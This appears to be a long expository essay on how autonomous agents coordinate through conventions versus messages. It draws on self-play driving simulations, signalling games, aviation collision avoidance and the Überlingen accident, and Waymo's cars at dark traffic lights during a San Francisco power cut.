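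The observations show that people can usually manage without messages, but not that they rely on conventions instead. Although priority rules applied at all six sites, with drivers having priority at five and pedestrians at the sixth, a zebra crossing, a pedestrian who steps out when a car slows down may be predicting its path rather than following a rule. Neither these counts nor the German motorway diaries can show whether the few signals people do give prevent accidents.

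### Road rules that nobody wrote

*Emergent Road Rules in Multi-Agent Driving Environments* (Pal, Philion and colleagues, 2020) tested whether simulated cars would develop road rules of their own. A car gained 1 point for reaching its destination and lost 1 for hitting something or leaving the road, with smaller penalties for slow progress and jerky driving. It earned nothing for keeping to a lane or obeying a light. Each car measured the distance to the nearest object in many directions, up to 50 metres away, as a laser scanner would. In all but one experiment, the cars could affect one another only by moving. The researchers report seven behaviours.

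| Behaviour | What the cars did |
|---|---|
| Traffic lights | Stopped at one signal and went at another |
| Lanes | Kept to the right-hand side at a junction with eight cars, in two lanes |
| Right of way | Left a junction in order of arrival about 85% of the time |
| Fast lanes | Sorted themselves on a one-way road, faster cars on the right and slower ones on the left |
| Following distance | Left enough room to slow down safely 98.45% of the time (human drivers: 99.56%) |
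| Pedestrians | Mostly stayed more than 6 metres from people on a crossing |
| Signalling | Sent one-bit signals that matched their direction of travel, when they had a channel |

Some of these are conventions in the strict sense, because a different pattern would have worked as well. The cars saw a traffic light as one of three numbers with no colours attached, and after each training run the researchers had to watch the cars drive to find out which number meant stop. The fast lane was on the right, although it is on the left in countries that drive on the right. Keeping a safe distance is caution rather than convention, because a car benefits from having room to brake whatever the others do. The figure for right of way is also weaker evidence of a convention than it looks, since a car that reaches a junction first will often leave it first without any rule.

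The rules emerged mainly because of poor perception and crowding. A car alone at a junction had no reason to obey the light, and cars with a clear view could sometimes cross safely on red. When Pal and colleagues blanked out some of the laser readings at random, the cars obeyed the lights more. Lanes became more distinct with 25% or 50% of the readings missing, but at 75% the cars learned poorly. In light traffic the cars circled the junction as if it were a roundabout, and in heavier traffic they kept to lanes and obeyed the lights.

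The crossing game suggests why. A driver who can't see well whether the other car is entering has to predict what the other driver will do instead of responding to it, and a shared rule makes that prediction reliable. Crowding creates more encounters in which a wrong prediction would cause a crash.

The cars made up for poor sight with rules, which partly answers the argument that agents need messages because each sees only part of the situation. But a message can reveal a hidden car, which no rule can do. In the experiment with a one-bit channel, the cars' signals also matched their direction more closely as their sight got worse, so poor sight made both messages and conventions more useful.

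### Gigaflow and 1.6 billion kilometres of practice

Researchers at Apple took the same approach much further. *Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play* (Cusumano-Towner, Hafner et al., 2025) describes Gigaflow, a simulator in which one neural network drives up to 150 road users on a shared map. Training covered 1.6 billion km, or about 9,500 years of driving, and took less than ten days on one machine with eight graphics processors. At the reported cost of under $5 per million km, the whole run cost less than $8,000.

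The cars can't signal to each other by horn, indicator or radio. Each one observes the position, direction, speed and size of up to 20 nearby road users, along with the road, the traffic lights and its own destination, but not where the others are going. Its 12 possible actions combine four changes to its forward acceleration with three to its sideways acceleration.

The cars drive differently because Cusumano-Towner and colleagues randomised their rewards. At the start of each episode, every car received its own weights, including a basic penalty of 0 to 3 for a collision and a penalty of 0 to 1 for crossing a stop line on red. Some cars therefore drove cautiously, others were likely to run red lights, and a few would drive against the traffic. Each car knew only its own weights. The researchers also had up to 5% of cars occasionally fail to see other vehicles, and up to 10% brake sharply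 for no reason. In a fifth of episodes, no traffic lights worked.

This variety addresses a weakness of self-play. A network that meets only identical copies of itself can learn to rely on their behavior, for instance by entering an intersection on green without looking because every copy stops on red. That habit leads to crashes when some cars run red lights. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues wanted a driver that could stay safe without the cooperation of others.

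By the end of training, the cars could handle situations in which human drivers might use a wave or a flash of the headlights. In one test, an obstruction forced several motorway lanes into one. After 100 million training steps (one step is one car making one decision), the cars drove out of their lanes and crashed, but after 100 billion, all of them got through reliably. In another test, three streams of traffic had to merge into one without traffic lights, which the cars mastered only after a trillion steps.

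In the best-known result, the trained cars drove over 3 million km on average before one of them hit something or left the road. For comparison, Cusumano-Towner and colleagues cite an average of one police-reported crash per 829,000 km in the United States, and one crash per 24,800 km in a study of San Francisco. The test was much easier than real traffic, though. All 50 cars on the map ran the same network, and the researchers set each one to drive safely, with the highest collision penalty used in training. They also restored ordinary traffic lights, removed the random variation in how the cars handled, and made each vehicle look slightly larger than it was to leave a margin.

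The result still shows that cars can share a road for a very long time without messages, but not how much of the safety comes from convention. Some of it must come from watching other cars and reacting to them, which every car had to learn because there were erratic drivers in training. The study also didn't include a version with messages, so it covers only one of the four conditions needed for a proper comparison.

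In the traffic junction experiments, cars without messages had a collision in 9% to 27% of runs. Gigaflow's cars, which also send no messages, probably do better because they can see more. The junction cars saw only the cells next to them, while Gigaflow's cars see up to 200 metres, and its simulator has no buildings or parked lorries to block the view. Gigaflow therefore hardly tests the case of a hidden car, where messages help most.

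Agents can also share a convention by reading it from a map. In *TerraZero*, a successor from the company Applied Intuition, Wu, Rangesh and colleagues (2026) trained cars without any examples of human driving and report that driving on the left emerged without explicit supervision. The maps explain much of this result, because they give each lane a direction and cars lose points for facing the wrong way. Pal's cars at the eight-car junction, by contrast, had to settle on a side among themselves. Reading the rule from a map is probably safer for agents from different makers, provided they all have the same map.

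Wu and colleagues also mixed simple rule-based drivers into the traffic so that the network wouldn't train only against itself. *Beyond Self-Play and Scale* (2026) found that the gains from longer self-play didn't carry over to unfamiliar traffic, though randomised rewards helped. *SPACeR* (2025) warns that drivers trained through self-play may fail to coordinate safely with people.

### The Tartu replication

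In August 2026, Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen of the University of Tartu in Estonia published *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving*, an attempt to reproduce Gigaflow's results on a map of their own city. They used a similar set of randomised rewards and again gave the cars no way to send messages. Their networks were about a tenth the size of Gigaflow's and had far less practice. The one they examined most closely had 57 years of simulated driving, compared with Gigaflow's 9,500.

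On three sets of routes in the driving simulator CARLA, the Tartu networks scored between 17 and 30 out of 100, while Gigaflow scored between 92 and 99. But the Tartu network that was examined more closely hit other vehicles and pedestrians about as rarely as Gigaflow did, and lost points mainly by running red lights, ignoring stop signs and leaving its route. On a second benchmark, built from recorded American traffic, it collided more often than Gigaflow, in 2.2% of scenarios compared with 0.43%.

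The researchers watched recordings of 110 red-light violations. About 84% came from a difference in definitions. CARLA penalizes a car that has passed the stop line but isn't fully inside the junction when the light turns red, while the training did not. In the other 16%, the car swung into the oncoming lane to get around the stop line and went through on red. Training did not penalize this because the stop line covers only the lane that enters the junction.

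The cars showed a milder version of the same pattern at stop signs. They had no reward for stopping, because the Tartu map doesn't distinguish stop signs from yield signs. Of 117 violations that Sisask and colleagues reviewed, 62% happened when there was nobody to yield to. In another 24% the car yielded but stopped before or beyond the sign, and the remaining 14% were dangerous.

The cars also treated pedestrians inconsistently. In 64 test scenarios with someone waiting at a crossing, the cars stopped 39% of the time. When the pedestrian was already walking, the cars stopped in front of the crossing in 14% of cases, passed behind the person in 71%, and cut across in front in 15%. One possible reason is that pedestrians in training followed fixed paths whatever the cars did. The cars could learn to steer around them, but the two could not develop a shared rule about who goes first.

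Sisask and colleagues also recorded which cars crashed during the last tenth of training. Each car's collision penalty was drawn uniformly from 0 to 1, so one car in ten was "careless", with a penalty below 0.1 and little incentive to avoid crashing. At least one of the two cars was careless in 49% of collisions. If carelessness made no difference, the figure would be 1 − 0.9² = 19%. Pairs of careless cars made up 1% of all pairs but 8% of collisions. If the 49% includes that 8%, the collision rates compare as follows:

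| Careless cars in the pair | Share of pairs | Share of collisions | Collision rate compared with two careful cars |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 81% | 51% | 1 |
| One | 18% | 41% | 3.6 times |
| Both | 1% | 8% | 13 times |

A careful driver thus gets only limited protection from its own care. Sisask and colleagues found that when one car had a low penalty, the other car's penalty made little difference, and they suggest that avoiding collisions takes cooperation from both sides. Gigaflow's 3 million km test included no careless drivers, so it doesn't show how safe its cars would be among them. A driver who exploits the others' caution could be worse than a careless one.

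The clearest test of whether the cars followed human rules involved 63 staged conflicts at junctions and roundabouts. In each, a car from a side road met one on the main road, and only the side road had a stop line. Sisask and colleagues placed the cars so that they would crash if neither changed speed. No pair collided, so the cars clearly had some way of avoiding each other, although with only 63 trials the true collision rate could still be as high as about 5%.

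The cars didn't do it by following the priority rule. The car on the main road, which has priority, gave way in 59% of the conflicts, and the car on the side road in 41%. Chance could easily have produced that split. When the researchers hid the stop lines from the cars and reran all 63 conflicts, the outcome changed in one of them.

Cars can therefore learn to avoid collisions without learning the rules that people follow. Because 62 of the 63 outcomes stayed the same, something other than the stop line determined who went first, perhaps speed, distance or the angle of approach. If the cars had settled on one of several patterns that would have worked equally well, they had a convention, though a different one from the highway code. They may instead have been reacting to each other's movements, without any convention. The test doesn't show which explanation is right, partly because the same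 network drove both cars, so each responded as the other had learned to expect. A human driver on the main road would expect the car from the side road to wait, and in most of these conflicts it would not have waited.

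## The case that messages and conventions depend on each other

A driver who switches on his left indicator relies on other drivers knowing what it means. When the rule of giving way to the right leaves three drivers stuck at a T-junction, they rely on someone to wave a car through. On a third view, such cases are typical, and asking how much safety comes from messages and how much from conventions makes no more sense than asking how much of a rectangle's area comes from its width.

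### Two flags and two codes

David Lewis used a simple game to explain how signals get their meaning. One player, the sender, sees the state of the world, and the other, the receiver, has to act without seeing it. Each state has one right action, and both players want the receiver to take it.

The smallest version has two states, two signals and two actions. Suppose a lookout at a blind bend can see whether the road is clear or blocked. The lookout raises a blue or yellow flag to an approaching driver, who then goes or waits. Two codes work perfectly: blue means clear and yellow means blocked, or the reverse.

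| State of the road | Code 1 | Code 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Clear | Blue flag, driver goes | Yellow flag, driver goes |
| Blocked | Yellow flag, driver waits | Blue flag, driver waits |

The colours give no reason to prefer either code. Once the lookout and the driver both use one, neither has a reason to switch alone, so the code is itself a convention. The game also has equilibria in which the flags mean nothing. If the lookout always raises the blue flag, the driver may as well ignore it, and if the driver ignores the flags, the lookout has no reason to vary them.

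If the lookout uses code 1 and the driver uses code 2, the driver goes whenever the road is blocked and waits whenever it is clear. Suppose the two states are equally likely and the payoffs are the same as in the crossing game: 1 for going on a clear road, −10 for going on a blocked one, and 0 for waiting. The results are as follows.

- With a shared code, the driver averages 0.5.
- If he ignores the flags, he does best to wait every time, and gets 0.
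- With different codes, he averages −5.

A misread message can therefore be much worse than no message. A driver who sees the flag that means "go" in his own code should obey it only if he is more than 10/11 sure that the lookout uses the same code. At the crossing, a driver must be equally sure that the other car will follow the yielding rule. The flag removes the need for a rule about who waits, but the driver must be just as sure of what the flag means.

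Larger codes are harder to match by luck. With three states and three signals there are 6 perfect codes, and with five of each there are 120. Two groups that each settled on a perfect five-signal code at random would match only once in 120 times.

This argument is correct, but the convention a message needs is about what a signal means, while the convention it might replace is about who goes first. An experimenter can therefore give every agent the same code and then add or remove the yielding rule, so the four-condition comparison is still possible. A shared code also applies far more widely than a yielding rule. Drivers who share a language can settle cases that no traffic rule covers, without agreeing on anything about them beforehand.

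### Pledges and when to drop them

Conventions can depend on messages too, because agents can't learn what has just happened from a rule they settled in advance. Jennings's *Commitments and conventions* (1993) gives the example of a team searching for a lost item. When one member finds it, only that agent knows the search is over, and the others will keep looking until it tells them.

Jennings proposed that all coordination comes down to commitments, which are pledges to do something, and conventions, which are rules about when to reconsider a pledge and what to do then. This sense of "convention" is much narrower than the usual one, so "revision rule" is a clearer name. Agents can plan around one another's pledges and use revision rules to cope when circumstances change.

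Suppose one warehouse robot has promised to bring a pallet that another robot must load. Jennings wrote a revision rule for agents with limited bandwidth, under which the first robot would behave as follows.

1. It drops the pledge if it has delivered the pallet, can no longer deliver it, or no longer has a reason to.
2. If it has delivered the pallet, it informs every agent whose work is connected with the delivery.
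3. If it drops the pledge for another reason, it informs every agent that can't succeed without the pallet.
4. It also informs agents that would merely have found the pallet useful, but only if the channel isn't overloaded.

The robots need messages to revise their plans and a shared rule for when to send those messages. Jennings adds that agents should ideally both know which revision rule applies. If they do, and the channel is reliable, the loading robot can take silence to mean that the pallet is still on its way. Without a shared rule, silence might mean that the first robot had given up and not thought to say so.

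How much this matters depends on how fast the environment changes. Jennings cites experiments by David Kinny and Michael Georgeff in which agents that never reconsidered their plans did better than agents that reconsidered them often. But in rapidly changing environments, a more sophisticated revision rule became considerably more useful.

The claim that all coordination works this way is harder to assess, because Jennings allows a revision rule to be empty. Shoham and Tennenholtz's robots, which circle a grid without sensors or messages, fit his scheme. Each robot is committed to moving at every step, and it never reconsiders that commitment or reports anything. Because the theory covers these robots, it can't show that conventions always need messages. So although messages always need some shared way of reading them, a convention can work without messages as long as nothing unexpected happens.

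Changing a convention usually takes messages as well. Suppose drivers in a town switch one by one from giving way to the right to giving way to the left. When a share *x* of them has switched, the probability that a meeting involves one driver of each kind is 2*x*(1 − *x*). Half of those meetings end in a crash, so the crash rate is *x*(1 − *x*), which peaks at a quarter of all meetings when half the drivers have switched. An announcement that everyone will switch on the same night avoids these crashes. Drivers hear it long before they meet at a junction, so it helps explain where their convention came from but isn't a case of explicit coordination.

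### Three layers of protection in the air

Aviation combines messages and conventions more thoroughly than road traffic does. Pilots follow right-of-way rules, controllers give them instructions by radio, and an onboard device warns them if a collision is still likely.

The rules of the air resemble those of the road. When two aircraft converge at about the same height, the one that has the other on its right gives way, and the other keeps its heading and speed. Russia had a different rule. *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004), from the German accident investigation bureau BFU, quotes it as requiring a pilot who sees another aircraft on his left to descend and one who sees it on his right to climb. Either rule requires the pilots to see each other in time, which is hard when two airliners are closing at 700 knots, or about 360 metres per second. Controllers therefore keep aircraft well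 apart, so pilots seldom need the rules.

The last layer is the Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS). TCAS II, the version on airliners, works independently of controllers. The FAA, the US aviation regulator, describes the procedure in its guide to the system.

1. The unit sends radio queries to nearby aircraft, whose transponders reply automatically. From the replies it works out the distance and closing speed, and divides one by the other to get the time left. For example, two aircraft that are 11.97 nautical miles apart and closing at 718 knots have 60 seconds.
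2. If the time is short, the unit issues a traffic advisory, which alerts the crew to look for the other aircraft. If the danger grows, it issues a resolution advisory, such as "climb" or "descend".
3. The first unit to detect the threat chooses up or down from the positions and movements of the two aircraft. It then sends a message that restricts the other unit to the opposite direction, and repeats it every second.
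4. The second unit checks for such a message before it chooses, and picks the opposite direction.
5. If both units choose at the same moment and pick the same direction, the one with the higher identification number reverses its choice.

The last step solves the problem of two drivers who both announce "I will cross". Without it, the messages would sometimes fail. The step is a convention in the strict sense, because a rule that the driver with the lower number reverses would have worked as well.

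The convention would not be enough without the messages either. In the late 1950s and early 1960s, engineers tried to design systems that needed no cooperation from the other aircraft. According to the FAA, they failed because the two aircraft have to move in complementary directions, which requires a reliable link between them. A rule like Russia's could in principle produce complementary directions without a link, but each unit would have to know which side the other aircraft was on. The bearings TCAS gives have limited accuracy, according to the *Procedures for Air Navigation Services* published by ICAO, the UN agency that sets international aviation standards.

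The unit can still give some protection when the other aircraft can't take part in the exchange, but how much depends on that aircraft's equipment.

| Equipment on the other aircraft | What a TCAS II unit can do |
|---|---|
| TCAS II | Agree on complementary directions |
| Transponder that reports height, but no TCAS II | Choose a direction by itself |
| Transponder that doesn't report height | Issue a traffic advisory only |
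| No working transponder | Nothing |

In the second case, the unit projects the other aircraft's current path forward and picks the direction that should give the most separation. Because the other pilot could manoeuvre in a way that defeats this advice, the unit keeps tracking the other aircraft and strengthens or reverses the advice if that aircraft moves the wrong way. The unit follows the same procedure if the other aircraft has TCAS II but no message has arrived. This is a reasonable fallback when a message is lost, though it still needs the transponder's automatic replies.

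According to safety studies reported by the FAA, TCAS would reduce near mid-air collisions to less than a tenth of the number without it, though it would cause a few that would not otherwise have happened. The studies assume that pilots respond as the system's designers expected.

### The Überlingen collision

On the night of 1 July 2002, a Boeing cargo aircraft and a Tupolev airliner collided near Überlingen in southern Germany, and all 71 people on board died. Both aircraft had working TCAS units, and a single controller in Zurich was handling both. They were flying at the same level, about 36,000 feet, on courses that crossed at right angles. The BFU reconstructed the last minute from the flight recorders.

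| Seconds before the collision | Event |
|---|---|
| 50 | Both units issue a traffic advisory |
| 43 | The controller starts telling the Tupolev to descend to 35,000 feet |
| 36 | The units advise the Boeing to descend and the Tupolev, which is just starting down, to climb |
| 29 | The controller repeats his instruction, and the Tupolev's crew acknowledges it |
| 22 | The Boeing's unit advises a faster descent |
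| 13 | The Boeing's crew reports that it is descending on TCAS advice, but the controller doesn't hear |
| 8 | The Tupolev's unit advises a faster climb |
| 0 | The aircraft collide at 34,890 feet |

The two units had exchanged messages correctly and selected opposite directions. On the Tupolev, the copilot pointed out that the advice was to climb, and the captain replied that the controller was guiding them down. The crew had two conflicting instructions and no settled rule about which to obey.

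Their own manual was contradictory. It described air traffic control instructions as the most important means of avoiding a collision and called the advice to climb a recommendation, but it also prohibited any manoeuvre against that advice. The manufacturer's guide called TCAS a backup to air traffic control, which pilots could take to mean that controllers came first. FlightGlobal reported that before the accident, standard Russian procedure put the controller's instruction first, while the procedures of Europe's Joint Aviation Authorities put the advisory first. ICAO (2002) reminded governments after the accident that its 1997 training objectives had told pilots to follow the advisory if the two conflicted. But the BFU found that other ICAO documents were unclear or left the choice to the pilot's judgement, and it listed the contradictory rules among the causes.

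Either layer alone would have been safer that night than the two together. The controller's instruction came too late to keep the aircraft the required distance apart, but the BFU concluded that it would still have prevented the collision if TCAS had not reacted, because the Boeing would have stayed level while the Tupolev passed below it. If both crews had followed their TCAS units, one would have climbed and the other descended, which would very probably have prevented the collision too.

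The order of priority matters, unlike the choice between driving on the left or the right. "Controller first" would not have worked at Überlingen, where the controller had told only the Tupolev to descend. If the Boeing's crew had followed its TCAS unit because the controller had given it no new instruction, both aircraft would have descended, as they did. If the crew had instead treated its assigned height as an instruction to stay there, it would have been safe, but a crew that reasons this way can never use TCAS while under a controller's direction. "Advisory first" avoids both problems because the TCAS units coordinate their advice to the two aircraft.

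ICAO amended its procedures in November 2003 to require pilots to follow a resolution advisory immediately, even against a controller's instruction, unless doing so would endanger the aircraft, according to the Flight Safety Foundation's *Bracing the Last Line of Defense Against Midair Collisions* (2004). Pilots must never manoeuvre in the direction opposite to the advisory. They must tell the controller as soon as their workload permits and return to their assigned course when the danger has passed. Warnings about a stall, wind shear or the ground still take precedence over TCAS. The UK CAA's *SERA.11014 ACAS resolution advisory (RA)* makes the same order of priority legally binding.

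Überlingen was only one reason for the change. ICAO's *Airborne Collision Avoidance System II (ACAS II)* (2003) compares Überlingen with a near-collision over Japan in January 2001, in which a controller had also given an instruction that conflicted with an advisory, and a crew had manoeuvred against the advice. Learmount describes another near miss, in which the crew of a Boeing 767 climbed on a controller's instruction although its unit then advised a descent. The other aircraft was also climbing, on its own unit's advice, and the two passed 400 feet apart vertically and half a kilometre horizontally.

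Engineers also changed the software. The units at Überlingen could reverse their advice only if the aircraft that would now be told to climb was already more than 100 feet above the other. Two aircraft descending together did not meet that condition. A later version, with standards approved in 2008, can detect that one aircraft is following another up or down and reverse the advice, so the design no longer relies on every pilot to obey the rule.

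### Dark traffic lights in San Francisco

In December 2025, a power cut in San Francisco showed how a fleet can overload the channel it uses for exceptions. The cut affected nearly a third of the city and disabled many traffic lights. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis there, programs its cars to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, where every car stops and drivers take turns. This convention requires neither working lights nor messages between cars.

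Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains why the convention was not enough. A car at a dark signal sometimes requested remote confirmation that its choice was the safest. Waymo had introduced these checks as a precaution when its fleet was small, and they had worked during smaller power cuts. This time the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals in a day, and the requests arrived faster than Waymo could answer them. Some cars waited so long for a reply that they added to the congestion.

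Fortune (2025) reported that cars stopped in place or pulled over with their hazard lights on, and cited local accounts of blocked junctions. Waymo suspended its service until Sunday evening. Another Fortune article (2025) notes that driverless cars generally stop when they are unsure. The same safe default protects Dresner and Stone's reserved junction when messages are lost, but there a car without permission waits outside the junction. A car that stops inside a junction can block everyone else, including an ambulance.

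A backlog can build up quickly. Suppose staff can answer 10 requests a minute. At 8 requests a minute, most cars get a prompt reply, but at 12 the queue grows by 2 every minute, and after an hour 120 cars are waiting. A confirmation service can therefore work well for years, as long as cars run into trouble at different times, and then fail when one event affects them all.

Waymo has since begun giving its cars information about regional power cuts so that they can cross dark junctions more decisively. The cars will still depend on a message, but one notice to the whole fleet can replace many separate requests for confirmation. With fewer requests, the fleet relies more on the four-way stop convention.

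In its account, Waymo doesn't give the number of requests the cars made, how long they waited or how many blocked a junction. The company blames most of the gridlock on the scale of the power cut, but without those figures outsiders can't check how much the backlog of requests added. A commentary from Stanford's Center for Internet and Society called on Waymo to be much more forthcoming about the traffic jams and other recent incidents.

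### Finding the layer that failed

These cases support the claim that working systems combine messages with conventions, but not the further claim that one can't measure what each contributes. Even if one can't divide a system's safety between the two, one can measure the effect of changing one while the other stays the same. For example, an engineer can ask how many more accidents would happen without TCAS if pilots and controllers carried on as before. The safety studies that the FAA describes answer this kind of question.

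Investigators can also establish which layer failed first. At Überlingen it was air traffic control. The BFU calculated that the controller needed to tell the Tupolev to descend at least a minute earlier than he did. He was working two screens alone while a colleague rested, and maintenance work had disabled the visual alert that would have warned him about two and a half minutes before the collision. A controller in Karlsruhe saw the danger about two minutes before the collision but couldn't reach Zurich by phone. The right-of-way rules didn't help, because neither crew could judge the other's path in the dark. In San Francisco, the traffic lights failed first and the confirmation service second, while the four-way stop apparently kept working.

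Messages and conventions can also work against each other, which is a harder problem for anyone who treats them as partners. Agents with both can be less safe than agents with only one, as the Überlingen collision showed. The Tupolev's crew already had two sources of instructions and needed a rule for choosing between them, so a third source would not have helped.

A priority rule doesn't entirely remove the conflict, because pilots have only seconds to follow it. ICAO says that resolution advisories usually come 15 to 35 seconds before the aircraft are closest, and that pilots sometimes ignore them or do the opposite. Controllers can also make the conflict worse without knowing it, because they may not learn of an advisory until a pilot reports it. At Überlingen, the Boeing's crew reported theirs 23 seconds after receiving it, and a call from a third aircraft drowned out part of the report.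 The BFU therefore recommended that ICAO develop an automatic link to inform controllers of each advisory. Waymo, by contrast, had too many messages, so it made its cars ask less often.

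## Whether a new driver fits into existing traffic

An airliner carries a collision-avoidance unit built to an international standard, so when it enters a new region it can coordinate with any other aircraft that has one. A driverless car entering a new city has no equivalent. Most of the drivers it meets will send it no messages, so it has to fit in with their conventions. Even a car that is designed to avoid crashes, and does avoid them among cars like itself, can cause them if it has learned different conventions.

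One such newcomer affects a disproportionate share of meetings. Ten cars form 45 possible pairs, and a newcomer among them belongs to nine of those pairs. If its convention clashes with everyone else's, a fifth of the possible meetings are unsafe, even though the other nine cars agree with each other.

### Left and right on a grid

*Learning Existing Social Conventions via Observationally Augmented Self-Play* (Lerer and Peysakhovich, 2019) is an early test of this problem, using ten simulated agents on a grid. Each agent sees where its own goal is and which agents are nearby. It gains 1 point for reaching its goal, then gets a new goal. It loses 5 points for hitting another agent and 0.1 for hitting a wall. Agents could get stuck never moving, so Lerer and Peysakhovich raised the collision penalty gradually over the first half of the 800,000 training episodes.

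The agents were trained together from scratch 20 times. In some runs they learned to keep left and in others to keep right, since nothing in the grid or the rewards favoured either side. Agents did well with the partners they had trained with, but an agent that moved into a group with the other convention scored much lower.

A newcomer could avoid this by watching the local traffic before joining it. Lerer and Peysakhovich assumed that its designers have a few observations of the existing group, each recording a situation *s* and the action *a* that an agent took in it. The designers then train a new group of ten in simulation. Each agent *i* tries to maximise

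expected reward + λ × Σ log π*ᵢ*(*a* | *s*),

where the sum covers the observations of the agent whose place it takes, and π*ᵢ*(*a* | *s*) is the probability that its own policy gives to the observed action. The logarithm is 0 when that probability is 1 and becomes more negative as the probability falls, so an agent loses by acting unlike the one it stands in for. The number λ sets how much imitation counts relative to reward, and Lerer and Peysakhovich set it to 1. After training, one agent leaves the simulated group and joins the real one.

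Twenty observations, two for each agent, were enough to lead the newcomer to the right convention. It then earned nearly as much reward as agents that had trained together. Training by imitation alone, without reward, failed on the same data because 20 examples are too few to teach an agent to find its way around a grid.

The combination needs so little data because the agent already learns to drive from the reward and needs the observations only to determine which side to drive on. Suppose that agents in a keep-left group are on the left in 90% of observations, and agents in a keep-right group in 10%. Two independent observations of agents on the left then favour the keep-left convention by 81 to 1.

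The method also worked where the right convention was much harder to find by chance. In one game, a speaker had 20 symbols for naming three landmarks, which allows 20 × 19 × 18 = 6,840 codes. Agents that had trained separately could not understand each other, but a relatively small number of observations let a newcomer learn its partner's code. In another game, two agents could each collect plants worth 1 point or catch a stag together for 5 points each. Agents that trained on reward alone did not learn to hunt together in any run, while newcomers that also had observations of hunters often did. A group may therefore have a good convention that a newcomer would almost never discover by practising with copies of itself.

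All this assumes that the existing group has a stable convention and that nobody gains by breaking it. Imitation can also mislead in theory. Suppose five agents choose A or B, and each earns a point for every other agent that makes the same choice. They should all make the same choice. But if training on the data makes one agent always choose A, the other four can settle on B, and the group learns a pattern that would not last if that agent were free to choose. Reducing λ to zero during training removes this risk, though Lerer and Peysakhovich found that a fixed value worked well enough.

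### Two tests that found no clash

Two later tests on maps of real roads found no sign that driving networks from separate training runs crash into one another, although the grid result suggests they should.

Vinitsky, Lichtlé and colleagues (2022) built *Nocturne*, a simulator based on recorded American traffic, in which a car sees only what a human driver might, within a 120-degree cone and with other vehicles blocking the view. They trained the same kind of network five times. They then tested every pair of networks on the same 100 scenes, with each network controlling half the cars. Mixed groups reached their goals and avoided collisions about as well as groups controlled by a single network.

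However, these networks drove poorly. In the main evaluation, 20.3% of cars hit another vehicle or the edge of the road within eight seconds, and collisions became much more common when a car's route crossed other cars' routes. Cars that can't yet handle a merge have no convention for merging, so two training runs can't produce conflicting ones. With so many collisions in every group, the test could also have missed an increase of one or two collisions per hundred cars. Vinitsky and colleagues warned that incompatible conventions might still appear as the drivers improved.

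Much better drivers have since passed the same kind of test. *Learning to Drive in New Cities Without Human Demonstrations* (Wang, Rahmani and colleagues, 2026) describes NOMAD, a method for moving a driving network from one city to another, such as from Boston to Singapore, without recordings of how people drive in the new city.

1. A network learns to imitate recorded human driving in Boston.
2. The researchers build a simulator from Singapore's lane map, speed limits and typical traffic density.
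3. Copies of the network practise there together. A car gains 1 point for reaching its goal and loses 0.75 for a collision or for leaving the road.
4. A further penalty discourages the network from drifting far from the way it drove in Boston.

The share of cars that reached their goal within a nine-second scene rose from 42% to over 90%. Wang and colleagues then mixed cars from five separate runs at 19 stages of training. At every stage, the cars' average success rate with partners from another run was within 0.3 percentage points of their average with partners from the same run.

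Both studies removed much of the choice that caused the clash on the grid. In Nocturne, each car's starting position and goal came from recorded human driving, so cars normally began and finished on the correct side of the road. NOMAD's map includes the direction of traffic, and all five runs began with a Boston imitator and stayed close to it. Wang and colleagues credit this common starting point for the agreement between runs. Cars trained from scratch in Singapore reached about 99% success among themselves. Mixing cars from several of those runs would be a harder test.

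### From Boston to Singapore

In the main test, one network controlled every moving vehicle, so there were no Singapore drivers for a newcomer to fit in with. The 42% therefore measures how well Boston-trained cars drive on Singapore's roads when all the cars around them are Boston-trained too. The rise to over 90% after adaptation is not evidence that a newcomer learned to fit in with local drivers.

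| Cause of failure | Before adapting | After adapting |
|---|---|---|
| Left the road | 36.0% | 0.9% |
| Collided with another vehicle | 3.9% | 0.7% |
| Ran out of time only | 20.5% | 6.5% |
| All failures | 57.7% | 7.7% |

Cars that left the road and collided are counted in both of the first two rows. About 35 of the 50 percentage points gained came from cars staying on the road. Collisions also fell by more than four-fifths, but they had caused few of the failures.

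The change of driving side mattered surprisingly little. Wang and colleagues mirrored the Singapore map so that cars from Boston could keep to the right, and success rose only from 42.3% to 44.0%. The cities also differ in lane widths, junction layouts and traffic density, which mirroring does not change. The habit of keeping right did cause some crashes on the original map. In one scene, two cars that started in the correct left-hand lanes each drifted to the right and collided head-on.

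A better test of fitting in placed one adapted car among vehicles that replayed the recorded movements of the city's human drivers. The car succeeded less often than it had among copies of itself, though still much more often than a car that had not adapted. Wang and colleagues suggest that it did worse because it had learned to merge and give way among cars that responded to it, and replayed vehicles can't respond. They also acknowledge that a map doesn't capture local driving culture. A map can show a Boston car which side of the road to use in Singapore, but not whether drivers there usually let others in.

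### Familiar and unfamiliar traffic

Driving networks do much worse among drivers that work differently from them. *Beyond Self-Play and Scale* introduces BehaviorBench, a benchmark that puts the same driving network into several kinds of traffic. Its harder half has 1,000 scenes chosen for heavy interaction, such as merges, blocked lanes and turns across oncoming traffic. The networks were trained by self-play for 100 billion steps and tested at intervals during training.

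Networks trained with a simple reward caused almost no collisions at any stage of training when they drove among cars of the kind they had trained with. They caused about ten times as many among cars that followed the Intelligent Driver Model, a standard set of rules for staying in lane and keeping a safe distance from the car in front. That number did not fall steadily with more training. A more detailed reward that also covered comfort and lane position made the gap larger. The networks caused the most collisions when driving among replayed human drivers.

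Cars that follow the Intelligent Driver Model aren't reckless or hard to predict. The most likely explanation is that the networks had come to depend on something their own copies do and these cars don't, such as making room at a merge. More practice with the same copies wouldn't push a network to lose that dependence.

The four sets of results fit together once one asks how the newcomer differs from the drivers it joins.

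| Test | Drivers the newcomer meets | What they have in common | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten agents on a grid | Another run of the same method | Rewards, but nothing that favours left or right | Runs with different conventions clash |
| Nocturne | Another run of the same method | Rewards, map, starting positions and goals from human driving | No clash found |
| NOMAD | Another run of the same method | Rewards, map and early training on Boston drivers | No clash found |
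| BehaviorBench | Another kind of driver | The same roads | About ten times as many at-fault collisions |

Two runs of the same training method usually have enough in common to produce the same conventions, unless the training leaves an arbitrary choice open, as it did in the grid. A new car may have little in common with human drivers or another company's cars except the road. Testing cars from separate training runs together is therefore a useful check for arbitrary conventions, but a car that passes can still be dangerous around human drivers or cars trained by other methods.

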